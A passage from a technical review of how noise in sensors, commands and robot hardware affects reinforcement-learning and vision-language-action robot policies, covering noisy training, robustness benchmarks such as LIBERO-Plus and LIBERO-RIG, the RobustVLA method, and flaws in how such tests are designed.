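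The study considers noise of 0.05 to be outside the range of typical hardware. However, it gives 0.1 to 0.2 m as the accuracy of good satellite positioning, which corresponds to 0.02 to 0.04 on its scale. The error grows fourfold somewhere between 0.02 and 0.05, so the tests leave out part of the range that matters. More importantly, the study doesn't test how a policy trained without noise performs under noise, so it can't show whether the noisy training phase helped.

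Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2020), in *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning*, trained policies to reduce the drag on a simulated cylinder. Air flowing past a cylinder sheds vortices alternately from each side, which adds drag. Each policy used 12 pressure sensors in the wake to control two small jets on the cylinder that can counteract this effect. The researchers trained 20 policies at each of several noise levels from 0 to 0.1 and tested them at levels from 0 to 1, all expressed as fractions of the average pressure.

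Unexpectedly, the policies trained without noise were slightly more robust overall than those trained with it. One of them reduced drag by 18.4 percent with no noise in the test, 17.8 percent at noise level 0.1 and 13.1 percent at level 1. Even at level 0.1, the noise was more than five times as large as the pressure variations in the controlled flow.

Paris and colleagues attribute this tolerance to feedback, which corrects a wrong action at the next step, and to the noise being independent between measurements. *Reinforcement-learning-based control of convectively-unstable flows* (2022) gives the same explanation for another simulated flow, where noise caused only small oscillations. The timing probably helps too, because one vortex cycle lasts about 22 control steps, so many random errors in the jets can cancel out before a vortex forms. If the vortices start to return, the pressure variations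 grow and become easier to distinguish from the noise.

The most negative result concerns a pole on a cart. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained PPO and RAP, a method that trains against a group of adversaries, for a million steps at several noise levels. They then tested each policy at several noise levels. According to the plasticity study, they found that observation noise during training lowers performance at every level of test noise.

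Glossop and colleagues found that less training noise was "almost always" better, even in noisy tests. The exception was random force on the pole, where strong training noise slightly improved results under strong test noise. Action noise made little difference except at certain high levels, where performance collapsed. Any observation noise during training reduced the score to nearly zero.

A score near zero suggests that these agents did not learn the task, rather than that they learned a policy that handles noise badly. In the simple balancing loop, the best correction under random noise is $K = 0.83$, which without noise still removes a third of the lean at each step. Training with noise should therefore produce a somewhat slower policy that still balances the pole, unless the noise is overwhelming. The agents probably never found such a policy. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the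 agents failed to learn the behaviour of the cart and the noise at the same time. To rule out a lack of training time, they trained PPO for up to two million steps and saw no improvement, but the results they show for this check are for forces on the pole, not observation noise.

Their supplement reports a more encouraging result for the same task and algorithm. They trained PPO without sensor noise but drew a new pole length, pole mass and cart mass from a range. The table gives the typical distance from the target state, so lower values are better.

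| Test | Fixed cart and pole | Narrow range | Medium range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cart and pole | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Noise on observations and actions | 2.53 ± 5.96 | 0.50 ± 0.11 | 0.63 ± 0.10 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |
| Lengths and masses 1.5 times as large | 17.3 | 11.4 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Varying the masses and lengths of the cart and pole between training episodes, a form of domain randomisation, helped policies cope with noise that was absent from training. Results for the fixed cart and pole varied very widely, so a few very bad ones may account for much of the gap. On a harder task with a simulated drone, domain randomisation had no clear advantage. Still, the cart-and-pole results suggest that variation between episodes can be much easier to learn from than noise at every step. When only the masses and lengths change, the readings remain exact and the agent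 can still learn which action led to which result.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. The episode ends when the pole falls, so an agent with noisy measurements also gets little experience of balancing. When control of the flow fails, the vortices return, but the agent can keep trying. The flow policy also had 12 sensors with independent errors, whereas the cart had a single reading of each quantity.

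In the flow simulation, the reward was based on the exact drag, even when the pressure readings were noisy. In a physical experiment, the drag has to be measured, so noise can corrupt the reward too. This may be why *Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control in Experiments* (2020), which used real rotating cylinders in a flow, found that noise reduction was necessary. OpenAI avoided part of the problem by giving its critic exact readings, and it could also collect 30 times as much experience for the noisy version of its task.

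Memory is another likely factor. The policies for the car and the flow used only current measurements, and the agents on the cart apparently did too. Without memory, a policy can't average readings over time, so training with noise can teach it little more than to react less. OpenAI's policy could combine readings, so it could learn more from noisy training.

The only direct comparison of memory and training noise cited here is a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions* (Rodić, 2025). Rodić trained PPO with and without an LSTM, and with and without observation noise. On a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 500, the LSTM alone lowered the score by 229 points in tests without noise but raised it by 132 at the highest noise level. In a simulated driving task, ordinary PPO fell from about 30 points to 10 as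 the test noise increased, while PPO trained with noise stayed above 18.

These results are weak evidence. The thesis gives the training noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, and the winner on the pole task differs between its results and its conclusion. The highest test noise was 0.5 for every reading, which is 29° for the pole's angle, although an attempt ends once the pole leans by 12°. All agents trained for only 100,000 steps, which may have been too few for the LSTM.

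None of these studies changed the task, the type of noise, the agent's memory and the amount of training one at a time, so the explanations remain untested. Until someone does, an engineer who adds noise to training should also train a policy without it and test both under the noise of the real sensors. If the policy trained with noise fails even when tested without noise, the remedy is probably to make learning easier, for example by giving the critic exact readings or increasing the noise gradually.

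## Measuring robustness to noise

A robustness test measures how quickly a policy's performance falls as its sensors or motors become less accurate. The result depends on where in the control loop the test adds noise and how it measures the size of that noise. Studies make these choices so differently that their conclusions often conflict.

### The standard test

The usual test uses a trained policy with fixed weights. The tester picks one kind of noise and a series of severity levels, runs the policy many times at each level and without noise, and plots the success rate against the level. The StableVLA tests of camera noise followed this procedure. Using the same starting positions at every level helps because easy and difficult starts then affect all levels equally.

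The number of attempts limits what a test can detect. If the true success rate is 90 percent, the measured rate typically differs from it by about 4 percentage points over 50 attempts and 1.3 over 500, by chance alone.

Suppose a test of two policies gives these success rates.

| Noise level | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 85% |
| 1 | 96% | 84% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 20% | 75% |

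Which policy is better depends on how often each noise level occurs in use. Averaged equally over the four rows, policy B succeeds in 81.5 percent of attempts and policy A in 76 percent. But a robot that has no noise 70 percent of the time, and levels 1, 2 and 3 for 20, 8 and 2 percent of the time, would succeed in 95 percent of attempts with policy A and only 84 percent with policy B. A single average means little unless the tester knows these frequencies, so the whole curve is more informative. It is most useful when the levels have physical units, such as millimetres or degrees, which an engineer can compare with a data sheet.

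### General benchmark suites

Several software packages provide ready-made faults for such tests. One is the Real-World RL suite, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released in 2020. In simulated tasks such as balancing a pole or walking, it can add Gaussian noise to observations and actions, delay them, drop readings or freeze them for several steps, and repeat old actions. It can also change a physical property between episodes, such as the length of the pole, and let it drift in one direction.

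Yuan and colleagues introduced safe-control-gym in 2021. The package simulates a pole on a cart and simple drones, and it can disturb the observations, the actions or the machine, for example by pushing the pole. The disturbance can be random noise, a single jolt or a repeating wave. The package includes the machines' equations, so engineers can test a learned policy alongside a classical controller. Glossop and colleagues used it to test training noise.

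Robust Gymnasium, which Gu and colleagues published in 2025, covers more than 60 tasks. It can perturb observations, rewards, actions and the environment, either at random or through an adversary that tries to make the agent fail.

These packages make it easy to repeat an experiment, but the tester still has to choose the size of the noise. They also mostly cover policies that take a short list of numbers as input. Tests of VLA models need camera images and written instructions as well, so researchers have built them on LIBERO.

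### Image noise in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven aspects of LIBERO's tasks: camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, object arrangement and "sensor noise". Sensor noise here means damage to the camera images, such as colour jitter and blur, so the results don't measure the effect of noisy joint readings. The table gives success rates for some of the models.

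| Model | Original images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 76.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 51.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 75.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 25.3% |
| NORA | 87.9% | 17.6% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 19.3% |

Without its wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT performs as well as UniVLA on the original images but succeeds twice as often on noisy ones. The ordinary benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to robustness.

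The wrist camera more than halved the loss for OpenVLA-OFT. In a separate test, Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera's image. Models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of attempts, so the wrist view alone is often enough to finish the task.

The benchmark sorts its 10,030 tasks into five difficulty levels according to how often four chosen models succeeded at them. A level therefore doesn't correspond to a particular amount of blur or jitter. Another model with different weaknesses might do well on some level-5 tasks, and an engineer can't tell which level matches a real camera.

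Fei and colleagues also retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 78.6 to 89.3 percent under image noise and from 55.6 to 92.8 percent under changes of viewpoint, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent with altered starting poses. The training runs contained the same kinds of variation as the test, so these gains don't show how the model would cope with an unfamiliar fault, which a later benchmark tested.

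### Hardware faults in LIBERO-RIG

*LIBERO-RIG*, from October 2026, leaves LIBERO's tasks unchanged and varies only the robot and its cameras. It applies eleven kinds of fault, each at five severity levels. The table gives the size of each fault at levels 1, 3 and 5, and the average success rate of eight models at level 3. Without faults, the average was 93.2 percent.

| Fault | Levels 1 / 3 / 5 | Success at level 3 |
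|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved around the workspace | 5° / 20° / 50° | 44.8% |
| Scene camera twisted in place | 2° / 10° / 25° | 59.6% |
| Robot base moved and turned | 1 cm, 2° / 5 cm, 10° / 15 cm, 25° | 69.2% |
| Commanded movements rotated | 2° / 10° / 25° | 75.2% |
| Different camera lens (field of view) | ±2° / ±8° / ±18° | 77.7% |
| Control rate other than 20 Hz | 25 / 50 / 100 Hz | 78.6% |
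| Table raised or lowered | 1 / 4 / 10 cm | 84.6% |
| Gripper pads worn or enlarged | 5 / 15 / 25% | 84.6% |
| Wrist camera twisted and shifted | 1°, 2 mm / 4°, 10 mm / 15°, 30 mm | 89.0% |
| Gain error in the commands | 5 / 20 / 50% | 90.8% |
| Noise on the reported hand pose | 2 mm, 0.5° / 10 mm, 2° / 50 mm, 8° | 93.1% |

Cui and colleagues tested nine VLA models, with 500 attempts for every combination of fault, level and task suite, or 881,500 in total. Averaged over all faults, the success rate fell to 91.4 percent at level 1, 84.5 at level 2, 76.7 at level 3, 59.1 at level 4 and 50.9 at level 5. These averages exclude one model because it was available only for the Long suite.

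The order of the faults depends partly on the chosen ranges. A camera shift of 20° and a gain error of 20 percent have no common scale, and camera shifts would have ranked lower in a benchmark that used smaller ones. Comparing models under the same fault is safer. The next table shows this comparison for six faults, with success rates averaged over all five levels.

| Model | No fault | Camera moved | Camera twisted | Movements rotated | Gain error | Wrong control rate | Noise on reported pose |
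|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 74.2 | 86.7 | 75.1 | 93.2 | 84.6 | 96.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 78.1 | 87.6 | 41.9 | 97.1 |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0 | 78.7 | 86.7 | 66.3 | 91.1 | 65.3 | 96.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6 | 59.0 | 70.1 | 67.3 | 91.0 | 66.1 | 96.4 |
| π0 | 91.9 | 57.5 | 70.1 | 65.2 | 88.1 | 77.5 | 91.2 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 29.5 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 55.7 | 92.7 |
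| MolmoAct | 84.5 | 21.5 | 35.3 | 50.7 | 75.9 | 50.0 | 84.5 |
| NORA | 83.8 | 11.6 | 24.9 | 46.0 | 77.1 | 59.9 | 83.8 |

OFT-Plus, which Fei and colleagues retrained on varied scenes, has the same architecture as OpenVLA-OFT. It did much better than OpenVLA-OFT when the scene camera moved or twisted, which its training had included. On faults that leave the camera images unchanged, such as rotated movements, gain errors and a wrong control rate, the two models differed by at most two percentage points. OFT-Plus also did no better with a shifted wrist camera, and its training had varied only the scene camera. Training on varied images evidently helps mainly with the variations it includes. In a small pilot by Cui and colleagues, retraining OpenVLA-OFT with randomly placed cameras similarly improved its results with shifted cameras on two suites but did not change its tolerance of motion faults.

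Rotated movements hardly affected X-VLA, which outputs target positions instead of relative movements. This is partly because the test rotated the movement that remained between the hand and the target, so the hand took a curved path but still arrived. A calibration error that rotated the target positions would make the hand stop in the wrong place.

### Where the noise enters

The mildest fault in the first table was noise in the reported hand pose, which left the motor controller's own reading exact. Cui and colleagues compared this fault with the same noise in the controller's estimate, testing OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial suite at four noise levels. Without noise, the model succeeded in 97.0 percent of attempts.

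| Noise (position, rotation) | Only in the report to the model | In the controller's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm, 0.5° | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| 5 mm, 1° | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 mm, 2° | 97.2% | 89.0% |
| 20 mm, 4° | 96.0% | 47.0% |

The right-hand column comes from 100 attempts per level, so the drop at 10 mm is uncertain, but the drop at 20 mm is far too large to be due to chance. A faulty joint encoder would usually give wrong readings to both the model and the controller, so the benchmark's standard test understates the harm.

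The models tolerated the false reports for different reasons. NORA and MolmoAct never receive the hand pose, so noise in it could not affect them. OpenVLA-OFT receives it but hardly uses it. When the strongest noise was added to the report and the picture stayed the same, its first command changed by only about 7 percent of a typical command's size. X-VLA does rely on the reported pose, and its success rate fell from 97.6 to 77.7 percent at the highest noise level, a drop hidden by the average over eight models.

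In the control-rate test, more frequent observations recovered most of the success lost by slowing the rate from 20 Hz to 5 Hz. At 5 Hz, the arm has four times as long to carry out each command, so it moves farther. In one example, the same eight commands moved the hand 4.8 cm at 20 Hz and 17.4 cm at 5 Hz. OpenVLA-OFT also receives no new observation until the arm has finished the block of eight commands, which takes 1.6 seconds instead of 0.4. At 5 Hz, its success rate fell to 10 percent of its normal value. Allowing four times as long for the task raised this to only 21 percent. Requesting a new block every 0.4 seconds raised it to 80 percent, even though each command still moved the arm much too far.

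### Checking that the task is still possible

A failed attempt is weak evidence about the policy if the fault makes the task impossible. For gain errors and rotated movements, Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with each command adjusted to cancel the fault exactly. These replays succeeded about as often as replays on a faultless robot, so a policy with knowledge of the fault could have compensated for it. For the camera faults, they checked whether the relevant objects were still in view. In 5 percent of attempts, at least one was almost never visible.

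The original plan was to exclude every condition that a scripted controller couldn't solve. But at least one VLA model did reasonably well in 29 of the 30 conditions the controller failed, so the controller was at fault. All the conditions were kept, because removing the hardest ones would have favoured the weaker models.

The data also allow a check on the software, because some models don't use every input that was disturbed. Shifting the wrist camera should not affect NORA, which doesn't use it, but 30 of 2,000 attempts ended differently from the corresponding attempts without a fault, for unknown reasons. LingBot-VA doesn't use the reported hand pose, but it scored 2.2 percentage points higher with the strongest noise on the pose than with none. Differences of this size between two models may therefore mean nothing, even with hundreds of attempts.

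### Noise in commands and images: RobustVLA

Guo, Wu and colleagues (*RobustVLA*, 2025) tested faults in both the inputs and the outputs of VLA models, then trained a model to tolerate them. They applied 17 perturbations on LIBERO: five to the commands, six to the images, three to the surroundings and three to the instruction. Commands in their tests range from −1 to 1. The table gives success rates for the original π0 and the version they trained, listing command perturbations first, then an outside push, then image perturbations.

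| Perturbation | Size | π0 | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Uniform command noise | up to ±0.04 | 63.5% | 69.8% |
| Gaussian command noise | standard deviation 0.3 | 31.4% | 36.0% |
| Constant command bias | 0.03 | 23.0% | 42.3% |
| Command replaced by an extreme value | 5% chance | 52.7% | 58.7% |
| Sudden spike in a command | 5% chance | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Push on the robot | 200 newtons, in bursts | 37.1% | 40.8% |
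| Gaussian image noise | standard deviation 70 of 255 | 51.4% | 93.8% |
| Dead pixels | 10% of pixels | 20.8% | 93.8% |
| Blur | 5-pixel filter | 93.7% | 95.5% |
| Colour changes | up to 40% | 61.7% | 69.5% |
| Image rotated | up to 20° | 73.3% | 94.4% |
| Image shifted | up to 15% | 74.6% | 92.7% |

In a separate test with increasing noise, π0 succeeded in 52.4 percent of attempts at a command noise of 0.05 and in none at 0.1. Guo and colleagues conclude that actions are the most fragile part of a VLA model and attribute this to compounding error in imitation learning.

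The complete failure at 0.1 is hard to reconcile with the table. Uniform noise of up to ±0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.058, yet π0 succeeded in 31.4 percent of attempts under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large. It also succeeded more than half the time when 5 percent of the command values jumped to an extreme. At least one of these figures is probably on a different scale or wrong, so the failure at 0.1 is weak evidence for a sharp limit.

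To make π0 more robust, Guo and colleagues changed its training. π0 produces an action by starting with random numbers and moving them step by step towards a suitable command. Its network learns the direction of these steps from demonstrations. For a recorded action $A$, random numbers $\epsilon$ and a mixing fraction $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the training loss is

$$L(A,o) = \left\| v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - (\epsilon - A) \right\|^2, \qquad A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon,$$

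where $v_\theta$ is the network's output. The new method adds two more terms:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(A,o) + \max_{|\delta_i| \le 0.03} L(A+\delta,\, o) + L\big(A,\, \omega(o)\big).$$

The second term changes the recorded action by the small $\delta$ that the network fits worst, and trains the network on that changed action too. The third trains the network to output the original action when given a damaged observation $\omega(o)$. This term also adds a small worst-case change to each pixel.

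Training has to choose a kind of damage $i$ at each step. The method picks the one with the highest value of

$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{N_i}},$$

where $r_i$ is how much that damage has increased the loss, $n$ the number of training steps so far, and $N_i$ how often training has used that damage. The first part favours harmful kinds of damage and the second favours rarely used ones. This rule, called an upper confidence bound, keeps training from spending most of its time on damage that the model can already handle.

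Average success across all 17 perturbations rose from 62.6 to 76.6 percent. BYOVLA, an earlier method that edits distracting parts of the image before π0 receives it, reached 64.0 percent. It gave no measurable gain on perturbations outside the images, which is consistent with the OFT-Plus result. A version of π0 trained on inputs damaged in randomly chosen ways reached only 61.8 percent. It handled dead pixels better than the original π0 but misleading instructions worse.

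Most of the improvement was on image perturbations, where the average over all six rose by 27 percentage points, compared with 9 points for the five command perturbations. One probable reason for the smaller gain on commands is that $\delta$ changes the recorded action but not the observation that follows it, so the network is never trained to recover from where a wrong movement would have taken the arm. DART provides that training by adding noise during demonstrations.

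Guo and colleagues also ran both models on a real robot arm after training with 25 demonstrations per task. They altered the motor calibration, disturbed the link to the motors, changed the lighting, corrupted the images and garbled the instructions. The new method's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than that of π0. On the one task they tested with more demonstrations, the gap narrowed. With 25 demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 37.5 percent of attempts and the new method in 92.5 percent. The rates were 60 and 92.5 percent with 50 demonstrations, and 65 and 95 percent with 100.

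### Comparing action noise with sensor noise

Studies that compare the two kinds of noise disagree about which is worse, and they measure them in different ways.

| Study | Size of sensor noise | Size of action noise | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* | amount added to each laser reading | chance of a random action | action |
| *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* | standard deviation on observations | standard deviation on actions | sensor |
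| Guo and colleagues | share of the largest pixel value | share of the command range | action |
| Cui and colleagues | millimetres and degrees on the reported hand pose | the same noise, in the controller | action |

The plasticity study concerns noise during training, so it measures how well an agent learns rather than how well a trained policy performs under noise. The other studies test different machines and add the noise in different places.

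Five percent noise on every pixel and on every command are very different disturbances, even though both are given as a share of their range. An image has tens of thousands of pixels, and independent errors in them partly cancel when a network combines neighbouring pixels. A command for an arm has only seven numbers, and an error in any of them goes straight to the motors.

Even identical units don't settle the matter, because the answer depends on how strongly the policy reacts. Take the hand that moves a fraction $k$ of the measured distance $e$ to a cup, and let $n$ be the sensor error and $m$ the execution error, both in centimetres:

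$$e' = e - k(e+n) + m = (1-k)\,e - kn + m.$$

The sensor error is multiplied by $k$ and the execution error by 1. With $k = 0.5$, execution errors therefore do twice as much harm as sensor errors of the same size, whether the errors are random or constant. By the same rule, if the balancing robot corrects by 1.5 times its measured lean, sensor errors do 1.5 times as much harm as equally large disturbances of its lean. Tests are therefore more likely to find that action noise is worse when the task involves slow, careful movements, and that sensor noise is worse when it demands strong, quick corrections.

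A fair comparison would start by converting both kinds of noise into hand movement, which is fairly easy for commands. In LIBERO, a full command of 1 requests a movement of 5 cm, so noise of 0.05 changes the request by up to 2.5 mm. In the example that Cui and colleagues measured, the arm completed only about 17 percent of a requested movement within one control step, so the error would be up to about 0.4 mm per step.

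A tester can measure the effect of image noise by showing the model the same scene with and without noise and recording how much its command changes. The noise has no fixed equivalent in millimetres because its effect depends on the model. Cui and colleagues ran this kind of test with noise in the reported hand pose. The strongest noise, 50 mm and 8°, changed OpenVLA-OFT's first command by 0.023, which is at most about 1 mm of requested movement. Uniform noise of up to ±0.05 on all seven command values changes the command by about 0.076, three times as much, even though it is much smaller than the pose noise.

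A fair comparison of the two kinds of noise also requires that they follow the same pattern over time. A constant gain error of 20 percent changes a full command by 0.2, twice the noise at which π0 is said to fail completely. Yet in *LIBERO-RIG*, π0 succeeded in 91.2 percent of attempts with this error, almost as often as without it. A gain error shrinks as the hand slows near the object, whereas added noise stays the same size during the grasp, when precision matters most.

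Finally, the test should scale noise to the errors of real hardware. Suppose an arm's movements are typically off by 0.5 mm and its camera's position estimates by 4 mm. The test would run the policy at one, two, four and eight times each error. If the policy starts to fail at eight times the execution error (4 mm) but at twice the camera error (8 mm), camera noise is more likely to cause failures on this robot, even though the policy is more sensitive to each millimetre of execution error. None of the four studies makes this comparison, so they don't show that either kind of noise is generally worse.

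### Weaknesses in test design

Many tests use only Gaussian noise drawn independently at every step. Feedback and averaging handle such noise better than they handle persistent errors. In tests by Guo and colleagues, π0's success rate was 23.0 percent with a constant command bias of 0.03, compared with 63.5 percent with random errors of up to ±0.04. Testing with random noise alone would have missed the more dangerous fault, so tests should also include at least an offset that stays the same for a whole attempt and one that grows slowly.

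Most tests also apply one fault at a time, although an old robot may have a loose camera and worn gears together. If two faults acted independently, each would leave the same share of successes whether or not the other was present. Let $s_0$ be the success rate without faults, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the rates with each fault alone. The expected rate with both is then

$$s_{12} = \frac{s_1 s_2}{s_0}.$$

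Fei and colleagues measured OpenVLA-OFT's success rate at 97.1 percent without faults, 76.7 percent with image noise and 59.7 percent with a changed viewpoint. If the two faults acted independently, the success rate with both would be about 47 percent. They then ran each single fault and each pair of faults 2,000 times. Pairs consistently lowered the success rate more than independence predicts, so testing faults separately makes a robot with several faults look safer than it is.

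An average over tasks can hide a task that almost always fails. In *LIBERO-RIG*, the eight models succeeded in about 73 percent of attempts with the most heavily altered gripper pads. But when the pads were enlarged and the task was to put a mug into a microwave and close the door, no model succeeded more than twice in 22 attempts. The gripper picked up the mug but dropped it on the way. An average over severity levels can also hide failures at a single level. Cosmos Policy ranked second of the eight models overall but succeeded in only 4 percent of attempts at a control rate of 5 Hz.

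Measuring rare failures takes far more attempts than most studies make. If a robot completes 500 attempts without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a robot that makes 1,000 grasps a day would average six failures daily. Success rates also treat all failures alike, whether the robot stops short of a cup or knocks it off the table.

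Many attempts at a few tasks can make a result look more certain than it is. Cui and colleagues made 168,000 attempts at severity level 3 with the eight models. Treating every attempt as independent gives a 95 percent interval of 76.5 to 76.9 percent for the average success rate. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and each suite has only ten tasks. Accounting for this gives a wider interval of 74.2 to 78.9 percent.

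Training also adds uncertainty. The VLA benchmarks usually test one published copy of each model, and a second copy, trained the same way from a different random start, might react differently to noise. Researchers can't measure this variation by running more attempts with the same copy. In smaller experiments, where it is practical to train a policy several times, the differences between copies are often large. If five copies have success rates with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their average still has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

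Most of these results come only from simulation. In LIBERO, objects stay still until the robot touches them, so a late reaction does less harm than it would with a moving object. Even so, a delay of 400 milliseconds cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97 to 1 percent in a pilot test. Cui and colleagues left delay out of the benchmark because software that waits for the arm to settle and then plans again removes the problem, but this works only if the scene doesn't change during the wait.

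The real-arm tests by Guo and colleagues show that their method helps outside the simulator. However, they don't report how many millimetres the altered calibration moved the hand, so readers can't place those results on the simulated curves. To check a simulated noise test, an engineer could measure the real robot's errors, add a known amount of noise to its readings and commands, and repeat the test at two or three of the simulated noise levels.
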